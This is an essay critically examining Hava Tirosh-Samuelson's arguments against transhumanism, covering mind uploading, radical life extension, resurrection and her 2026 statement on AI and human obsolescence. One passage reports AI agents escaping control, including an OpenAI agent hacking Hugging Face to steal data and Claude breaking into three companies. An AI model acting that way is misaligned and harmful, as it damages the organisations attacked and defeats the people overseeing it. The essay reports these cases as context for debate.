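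A man visits his sick brother and gives him his full attention for half an hour, but then starts to think of him as a problem to fit around work. At the next visit, the man has to make the effort to be attentive again, and no device can make that effort for him.

Tirosh-Samuelson calls the transhumanist idea of perfection more "static, instrumentalist, and atomistic" than hers. "Static" is hard to defend, since More's first principle is "perpetual progress" and Bostrom describes human nature as a "work-in-progress". Transhumanists may not even need an idea of perfection, because they might only want to keep improving. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) put this choice between "better" and "perfect" in the subtitle of *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*.

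Tirosh-Samuelson's complaint is stronger when she says that transhumanists care about performance and accomplishment instead of moral integrity. A man with a flawless memory can still neglect his brother. But technology might help with moral effort too. If poor sleep makes the man short-tempered, a sleeping drug may make him a better listener, though he still has to make the effort to listen. Tirosh-Samuelson allows that technology can play a part in relationships, so her account is an argument against using it to replace ethical effort, but not against using it to make that effort easier.

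### Would an upload be me?

Tirosh-Samuelson argues that an upload of her mind would not be her, because being her requires her body and the upload does not have it. She calls the upload "only a digital representation of me", which may outlast her and matter to a few people who care about her, but does not make her immortal.

Many transhumanists reject the first premise. Farman explains that they think the mind can be reduced to information, which they consider more fundamental than the brain's biochemistry. On this view a person is a pattern, much as a novel is a sequence of words that survives the burning of one copy if another remains. Tirosh-Samuelson replies that each personality is unique and therefore can't be reduced to a pattern. She cites the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the face of another person is the source of moral obligation. But a pattern can also be unique, just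 as each novel has its own sequence of words.

Copying is a bigger problem for the pattern view. Suppose a technician makes two uploads from one scan of a woman's brain. Each has her memories and character, but they soon have different experiences, and one may be deleted while the other continues. They are two individuals, so they can't both be identical to her, and neither has a better claim to be her.

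Weir, in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, develops a related difficulty from the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit distinguished an intuitive, nonreductive view of identity from a revisionary, reductive one. On the nonreductive view, whether some future person is me is a further fact, beyond any physical or psychological continuity between us. On the reductive view, identity consists only of such continuity. Weir argues that the standard reason for wanting to become posthuman, which is to enjoy the better life oneself, makes sense only on the nonreductive view. But if identity is a further fact, copying someone's memories does not guarantee that the person survives. This challenge is more serious for uploading than Tirosh-Samuelson's own argument, because it does not assume that a person needs a particular body.

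Her argument must also account for uploads that get new bodies. Kurzweil expects uploaded people to project bodies at will, including physical ones made of swarms of tiny robots. If being the same person required only some body, such an upload would qualify, so she must mean the person's original body. Since surgeons replace hips and hearts, and cells replace much of their own material over the years, that body must be a living one that continues without a break, rather than a fixed set of parts. This requirement rules out scanning a brain and building a replacement elsewhere, but it less clearly rules out replacing the brain's cells one at a time while the person stays awake.

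The argument is valid, but its first premise needs a defence that she does not give. She can't simply take it from Jewish tradition because, as she reports, Maimonides expected the most developed minds to enjoy immortality as pure intellectual activity, without bodies. By her account, some of the thirteenth-century debate over his legacy concerned whether this kind of immortality leaves out what makes each person distinctive.

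She also repeats several Christian theologians' criticism that cybernetic immortality revives the old belief in a soul separable from the body. The comparison is only partly fair, since a computer pattern always needs a physical medium. The computer scientist and theologian Noreen Herzfeld makes a better objection, that "eternity" here means only a very long time. Kurzweil concedes that information does not last forever and survives only while it remains useful and accessible.

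### Radical life extension

The argument against uploading does not apply to someone who takes a drug and lives to 150, because that person keeps the same living body. So Tirosh-Samuelson needs separate reasons against radical life extension, which she develops mainly in reply to the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey.

In *Ending Aging* (2007), de Grey treats ageing as damage that engineers can repair. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have some genes of their own, which free radicals damage over time. De Grey proposes to put backup copies of these genes in the cell nucleus, where they would be safer, so that the cell can keep making the proteins it needs. Other treatments would destroy worn-out cells and clear away accumulated waste. He compares the body to a vintage car, which can run far beyond its designed life with regular maintenance.

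Tirosh-Samuelson objects that people are not machines. This is true, but a surgeon can treat the heart as a pump without believing that the patient is a machine. She also denies that ageing is a disease. She says it brings wisdom and compassion, partly because people have to face growing frail, and she blames the wish to avoid it on a "cult of foolish youth". *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical* (Levin, 2024) similarly argues that transhumanism, which aims at agelessness, reflects attitudes already present in the broader culture. Frailty does teach some people patience, but dementia also comes with age and destroys much of what people have learned. This is one reason Tirosh-Samuelson supports research on Alzheimer's disease.

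She told Peters that the Earth can barely sustain its present population, and that longer lives would bring more wars, conflict, boredom and emptiness. In the Metanexus essay she asks what people would live for if they had 150 or 500 years. Many already lack a purpose, and she does not want to prolong that condition indefinitely.

Bostrom gives a very different picture in "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the passage in which the reader has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever, finds each day a joy and has invented art forms that draw on new cognitive capacities. This suggests an answer to the worry about boredom, since people whose abilities keep growing would find new things to do. Sorgner reports in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* that Bostrom concludes many people would be better off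 as posthumans.

Neither Bostrom's imagined birthday nor Tirosh-Samuelson's prediction of emptiness is evidence of whether a long life would be happy or miserable. But Bostrom has less to prove. If some people would enjoy living to 170, they have a reason to want life-extending treatment, and those who grew tired of life could stop taking it. To establish that nobody should pursue radical life extension, Tirosh-Samuelson must show that it would harm most of the people who chose it, or harm everyone else.

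Her reasons should also be tested against the past. Life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and a critic then could also have predicted crowding, conflict and boredom. The crowding argument would have been stronger then than it is against life extension now, because a child saved by a vaccine usually grows up to have children, whereas a woman of ninety who lives another ten years adds one person to the population for ten years. Yet hardly anyone thinks doctors should have withheld the vaccines. The countries where people live longest, such as Japan and Switzerland, are also not especially violent.

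Tirosh-Samuelson can answer that most of the past gain in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths. Vaccines let more people complete a life with "a beginning, a middle, and an end", while radical life extension would take away the end. This distinction does not help her arguments about crowding and boredom, but it supports her argument that mortality gives life meaning. She thinks people who know they will die make decisions differently and live less superficially.

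Jonas gives the best version of this argument. He called mortality the "narrow gate" through which value entered an otherwise indifferent universe, and thought death was the necessary counterpart of natality, the arrival of new people, who bring novelty and creativity. If almost nobody died, almost nobody could be born without the population growing indefinitely, and few people would be seeing the world for the first time. Even someone who would love to live for a thousand years can still recognise this as a loss.

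But Jonas's argument applies mainly to a society in which death has become rare. If people lived to 150, they would still die and there would still be children. The argument also concerns society as a whole, so it gives a particular woman of eighty little reason to refuse a treatment that would let her live to a hundred.

### The resurrection of the body

Tirosh-Samuelson cites the Jewish doctrine of resurrection to show how much the body matters. In her account, the covenant between God and humanity presupposes that embodied humans will continue to exist. Jews who hoped for bodily resurrection hoped to live again as embodied people, so they did not regard the body as a disposable container. The doctrine gives anyone who accepts it a good reason to find uploading unattractive.

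It helps much less against life extension, because resurrection is also a hope for victory over death. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 9* (2023), Peters compares resurrection with radical life extension and cybernetic immortality and asks which is most inviting. Tirosh-Samuelson told him that to be human is to be mortal. If resurrected people never die again, either they are no longer human or mortality is not essential to being human. She could follow Maimonides, who held in his *Treatise on Resurrection* that the resurrected would eventually die, but many believers have hoped that the resurrected would live forever.

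She could also say that God raises the dead, whereas transhumanists expect to defeat death "through engineering", as she put it in a 2017 passage that Sherbert quotes. But this would repeat the charge of techno-idolatry, and it gives no reason to think that a very long life would be boring or shallow. Navon does not treat divine action and engineering as alternatives, since he thinks ethically guided technology can help bring about the final era.

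Resurrection is also a problem for her argument about uploading. If God can remake a body that has decayed and the person who wakes is still me, then being me does not require a living body that continues without a break. She would need another reason to deny that a person rebuilt from a scan could be me, perhaps that only God can guarantee a person's identity.

### Is her view of human nature static?

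*Theology and Science* published her 2018 article with two short replies, Brian Patrick Green's *The Technology of Holiness* (2018) and Gouw's *Optimistic Yet Disembodied* (2018). In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 12*, Peters later asked Green whether there could be a Catholic transhumanism, and Green answered yes and no. In the text, which the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics also published, he says that people can and should do better ethically, but he opposes using technology to "manipulate humanity into something impossible". Like Tirosh-Samuelson, he distrusts utopias, but he does not reject transhumanism outright as she does.

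Gouw returned to the subject in the 2026 debate, objecting that human nature is "quite static" for Tirosh-Samuelson and that she treats preserving present biological humanity as a moral goal in itself. Gouw starts from Jesus Christ, whom he regards as showing the human nature God intends. He expects divine grace to transform people, possibly with the help of technology. A Jewish or secular reader has no reason to accept this starting point, but can still ask why human biology should stay as it is.

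Tirosh-Samuelson's remarks to Peters complicate the objection. She said that ideals of perfection depend on culture and society, and that even Aristotle's idea of happiness needs to be understood historically. This is not a contradiction if she means that people's ideals change while their embodied, mortal condition does not. She also accepts medical treatment and slow evolution, so "static" is somewhat too strong.

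But her historical view of ideals conflicts with an argument she made in the Metanexus essay. If happiness is a social construction, she can't fault transhumanists merely for departing from Aristotle's objective standard. She has to argue instead that a life devoted to other people is better than one devoted to greater performance. She can make a good case for that, but people who live to 150 could also devote themselves to others.

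## Artificial intelligence and the obsolescence of humanity

Manufacturers practise planned obsolescence when they design a product to go out of date so that customers will buy its replacement. Tirosh-Samuelson uses the phrase for the transhumanist goal, which she describes as the deliberate replacement of biological humans. This charge concerns the whole species, whereas her arguments about uploading and long life concern their effects on the people who choose them. In 2026 she extended the charge to artificial intelligence.

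### From Moravec's robots to Chautauqua

In her 2012 *Zygon* essay, Tirosh-Samuelson wrote that transhumanists expect the human species to "bring about its own planned obsolescence". Her main evidence was Moravec's forecast. In her summary, which draws on Geraci, people first upload their minds into supercomputers, and machines take care of humanity's material needs. The machines eventually tire of this and spread through the universe, turning it into an "extended thinking entity". An "Age of Mind" follows the "Age of Robots", and in the end only computations remain. In Kurzweil's gentler forecast, people augment themselves while remaining recognisably human, then upload their minds voluntarily.

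She made the charge to a wider audience in August 2016, at the Chautauqua Institution in New York State. Other speakers that week had argued that artificial intelligence and robotic bodies continue a process that began with stone tools. According to The Chautauquan Daily, she answered by distinguishing two kinds of transcendence. Horizontal transcendence means modest improvements to human life, such as reading glasses. Vertical transcendence is the attempt to end the human condition and turn the species into something else, including through immortality and merging with machines. "They basically want us to commit suicide in a sense," she said, so that a new species can take our place.

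The distinction is a fair reply to the argument from stone tools, because a series of small steps can still lead to an outcome people would reject. The word "suicide" is harder to justify. It depends on her view that an upload would be a different person, which Kurzweil disputes. If she is right, people who upload themselves expecting to survive will die by mistake. That is a good reason to warn them, but it isn't suicide, because they don't intend to die.

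By 2021 she was writing more about the present, and Sherbert reports that in *The Paradoxes of Transhumanism* she judged futurist ideas by their effects today instead of their distant promises. She drew on Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting and selling information about people's behaviour, and said that technology companies treat human beings as "raw material". She called algorithms the "new masters of the universe" and warned that they were displacing workers and human judgement. She also feared that algorithmic and autocratic rule would combine into a new kind of totalitarianism.

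### How this differs from losing control

Peters introduces Tirosh-Samuelson's 2026 statement with news of AI agents escaping control, which raises the fear that machines will do things their makers never wanted. He relays OpenAI's report that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal data, and Anthropic's report that its model Claude had broken into three other companies. He also quotes a petition in which AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

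Tirosh-Samuelson objects to what some developers of artificial intelligence want to achieve with it. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the ablest humans, and it obeys every instruction. They use it to help everyone on Earth upload their minds, with everyone's consent. Someone worried only about control would have no objection, but Tirosh-Samuelson would consider this a catastrophe because no embodied humans would be left.

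Better monitoring of AI agents therefore does not answer her objection. Her own remedies are also limited, because a badly trained agent could still break into a company's computers even if every engineer abandoned transhumanism.

### The statement of 2026

In Peters's debate, Tirosh-Samuelson opposed the motion that global society should support advancing AI to enhance humanity and even to generate a posthuman species. She wrote that the ubiquity of AI "reflects the triumph of transhumanism". In her account, AI will first produce enhanced humans, who will later become a "human-machine hybrid" that makes biological humans obsolete.

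Most of the statement is about harms that she thinks AI has already done. She says it has given a new class of "tech oligarchs" unprecedented political power and helped authoritarian regimes watch and oppress their critics. She blames it for massive job losses, alienation from one's own work, economic exploitation and fraud. She also blames it for weakening social bonds, increasing inequality and injustice, exploiting vulnerable people, spreading deception, and worsening violence, loneliness and depression. In her view, it has deprived young people of creativity, made them less able to think for themselves, and worsened the ecological crisis by using up water and rare-earth minerals. She also says AI has made young people and adults aggressive, abusive and lacking in empathy, especially through social media.

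Tirosh-Samuelson makes an exception for medicine, where AI has worked "in a life-affirming way". Yet she later says that AI "is not a life-affirming technology" and that it "spreads destruction and death". These statements conflict unless she means the later claims as a judgement on AI's overall effect, but she does not weigh the medical benefits against the harms, as that judgement would require.

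She makes four proposals:

1. People should educate themselves about AI and transhumanism, because they cannot regulate what they do not understand.
2. Critics should concentrate on the makers of AI, whom the public idolizes, and hold them accountable for the damage they have done.
3. Governments should tax technology companies to repair the damage. The money should also compensate people who lost their livelihoods and people whose work the companies "fraudulently exploited" to train AI.
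4. Critics should attack transhumanism itself, including its assumptions about human life and its "necrophilous orientation". Fromm used the word "necrophilous" for people drawn to what is dead or mechanical.

These proposals are mild compared with her diagnosis. She says she opposes AI, but she asks for careful regulation rather than a ban. Taxing an AI company could compensate an illustrator whose pictures it used, but it would not prevent anyone from trying to create posthumans. Only her fourth proposal directly addresses planned obsolescence, and it relies on persuasion.

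The statement ends with the choice Fromm posed in *The Sane Society* between robotism and humanism. Tirosh-Samuelson thinks his prophecy has come true. She repeats the verse from Deuteronomy that closes the book, in which Moses sets life and death before the Israelites and tells them to choose life.

Fromm mainly feared that people would become like robots. He thought that both Western capitalism and Soviet communism produced conformists with little say over their own work, and he wanted workers to share in managing it. A clerk who reads from a script all day and never questions it fits his description, even in an office without computers. *The Sane Society* therefore supports Tirosh-Samuelson's complaint about alienated work more than her prediction about posthumans. It also suggests that the way work is organised can make people robotic without AI.

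### The pope's encyclical

Tirosh-Samuelson says that she fully agrees with *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) that discusses artificial intelligence. She then quotes a sentence, as though from the encyclical, saying that global society "should not support the advance of AI technology" for enhancing humanity or generating a posthuman species. The sentence is the motion of Peters's debate with "not" added, and she almost certainly presented it as the encyclical's by mistake.

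In a passage Peters quotes from paragraph 117, Leo warns that scientific and technological advances turn against humanity when they are "detached from moral and social progress". He approves of integrating technology into a vision centred on human beings and their relationships, but rejects an outlook that "devalues human limits and promises a purely technical form of salvation". His criticism closely matches Tirosh-Samuelson's charge of false messianism, though he does not condemn AI as such in this passage.

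She also says that Pope Leo wants to disarm the advance of AI towards superintelligence, whereas she wants careful regulation of AI research. Peters, in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, also sums up Leo's position with the word "disarm". Disarming something sounds stricter than regulating it, since regulating a weapon doesn't remove it. If so, she is more permissive than Leo about superintelligence, which is surprising given her view that AI spreads death.

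### Does transhumanism aim at obsolescence?

The definition of transhumanism that Tirosh-Samuelson took from Bostrom in 2012 includes improving the human condition, eliminating ageing and making the technologies widely available, but it does not mention replacing anyone. Her evidence for obsolescence comes mostly from forecasts of cyber-immortality, which she assigned to one of the movement's two strands. But she did not limit the charge to that strand, even in the 2012 essay. She said there that technological and cultural posthumanists alike envision "the eventual obsolescence of the human species", and in 2026 she called the whole of "trans-posthumanism" a programme for it.

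Tirosh-Samuelson's charge is largely right about Moravec, who imagined a future without biological humans and presented it as progress. But the charge is wrong about transhumanists who want people to stay healthy until 150, or who want people who decline enhancement to go on living as they do now.

Tirosh-Samuelson could reply that the result matters more than anyone's intention. Suppose parents choose embryos for intelligence, their children accept neural implants because employers expect them, and after six generations no unmodified people remain. Nobody planned this, and each person consented to each step, but those who preferred to remain unmodified may have had little real choice. If present human nature is worth keeping, something valuable has been lost.

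This worry is more serious than the one about Moravec's robots, because ordinary competition is enough to make it come true. But "planned" is then the wrong word for the outcome, and criticising transhumanist ideas would do little to prevent it. People who refuse enhancement would need practical protection, such as laws against requiring implants for a job.

### Did transhumanism produce artificial intelligence?

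In 2026 Tirosh-Samuelson called transhumanism "the ideology that gave us AI". In her earlier *Zygon* essay she had described the reverse, with cybernetics, robotics and artificial intelligence inspiring people to look for a new worldview. The dates support the earlier account. The Macy conferences on cybernetics began in 1946, and the Dartmouth workshop established artificial intelligence as a field in 1956. Huxley's essay on transhumanism appeared in 1957, and the World Transhumanist Association was founded in 1998. She also said in 2026 that the cybernetic revolution "culminated in AI", which is a better explanation of AI's origins than transhumanist ideology.

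A narrower claim about today's AI companies is better supported. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) argue that a group of overlapping movements motivates the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do as wide a range of intellectual work as a human can. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the members, funders and utopian hopes these movements share, and argue that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics.

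The early history of DeepMind, now part of Google, fits this account. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, approached the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil helped start. Tirosh-Samuelson had pointed to similar connections. In 2012 she named Bainbridge and Mihail Roco as enthusiasts with influence at the National Science Foundation, and at Chautauqua she mentioned Kurzweil's engineering post at Google.

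These connections show that transhumanist hopes helped bring some people and money into the field, but not that AI would not exist without them. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most current language models, while working on machine translation. Companies also have commercial reasons to sell AI, and a hospital can buy software to read scans without having any opinion about posthumans.

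This is the basis of Gouw's objection that she conflates AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism. He thinks this conflation makes history look predetermined, with AI leading to enhanced humans, then to posthumans, and finally to the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. He finds it ironic that she criticizes transhumanists for believing in inevitable progress while telling a story of almost equally inevitable destruction.

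Gouw is right about the conflation, which lets Tirosh-Samuelson use evidence about social media as though it were evidence about a plan to replace humanity. He is only partly right about inevitability. She does write that the transhuman "will morph" into the posthuman and that regulation may have come too late, but her proposals and her appeal to choose life make sense only if people can still change the outcome.

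### Who is responsible for the harms?

Gouw also denies that inequality, misinformation, alienation and exploitation are unique to AI. He attributes them to older systems, including concentrated capital, surveillance capitalism, militarization and failures of regulation. He would ask who owns AI, who benefits from it and who bears the risks. Sherbert similarly complains that Tirosh-Samuelson blames transhumanism for the effects of digital capitalism.

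Tirosh-Samuelson had partly conceded this in 2021 when, according to Sherbert, she argued that digital technologies had intensified loneliness, racism, misogyny and economic hardship but had not caused them. In 2026 she wrote that AI "has caused" economic disruption and "has turned" people into abusers. Her earlier wording was more careful and easier to defend.

Suppose a publisher dismisses its translators and uses an AI system trained partly on their books. The system made the dismissals possible, but the publisher chose to keep all the savings, and the law allowed the AI company to use the books without paying. With different owners or different laws, the translators might have used the same system to work shorter hours for the same pay.

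In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater*, Peters quotes Herzfeld's view that AI is a tool and infers that people remain morally and legally responsible for what it does. Tirosh-Samuelson's proposals to tax companies and compensate workers also hold people responsible, so her remedies are close to Gouw's. Critics who accept his diagnosis could support both proposals without believing that transhumanism caused anything.

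Her claim about "massive losses of jobs" went beyond what economists found in 2025. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work, with no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025) looked at the whole American workforce and found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because a sharp loss among young workers in some occupations can be too small to show in national totals. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so these results do not rule out larger losses in 2026.

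Her worry about young people's thinking has better evidence behind it, though that evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without it, the students who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely prevented the later loss.

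The students with the ordinary chatbot had probably let it do work that they needed to do themselves, which is close to what Tirosh-Samuelson fears. But the experiment covered only a few mathematics lessons, and it does not show that AI has damaged a generation's creativity or general ability to think. The other chatbot's result also shows that the harm depends heavily on how people design and use the tool, which is a reason to regulate AI in schools rather than reject it.

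### The makers of AI

Tirosh-Samuelson portrays the makers of AI as oligarchs who fantasize about eternal life and need reminding that they will die. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their position is hard to reconcile with a plan to replace humanity with machines. The employees' petition also suggests that many people who build AI do not welcome every advance. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in an essay that Peters quotes in the episode on Mercer, wants superintelligence to improve everyone's "lives, work, communities, freedom and safety".

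Tirosh-Samuelson has reason to distrust such reassurances. They are easy to make, and Altman, Brockman and Zuckerberg lead companies that profit from more capable AI. Peters similarly calls Zuckerberg a prophet who will himself profit. But if she discounts their reassurances, she cannot simply take Kurzweil's or Moravec's forecasts as the real intentions of the whole industry. She would need evidence of what particular companies are trying to build.

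Her complaint about power holds even if Altman and Brockman are sincere, because "human control" could mean control by voters and courts or by a few executives. OpenAI could keep superintelligence under its executives' control and still leave the translators without work or compensation.
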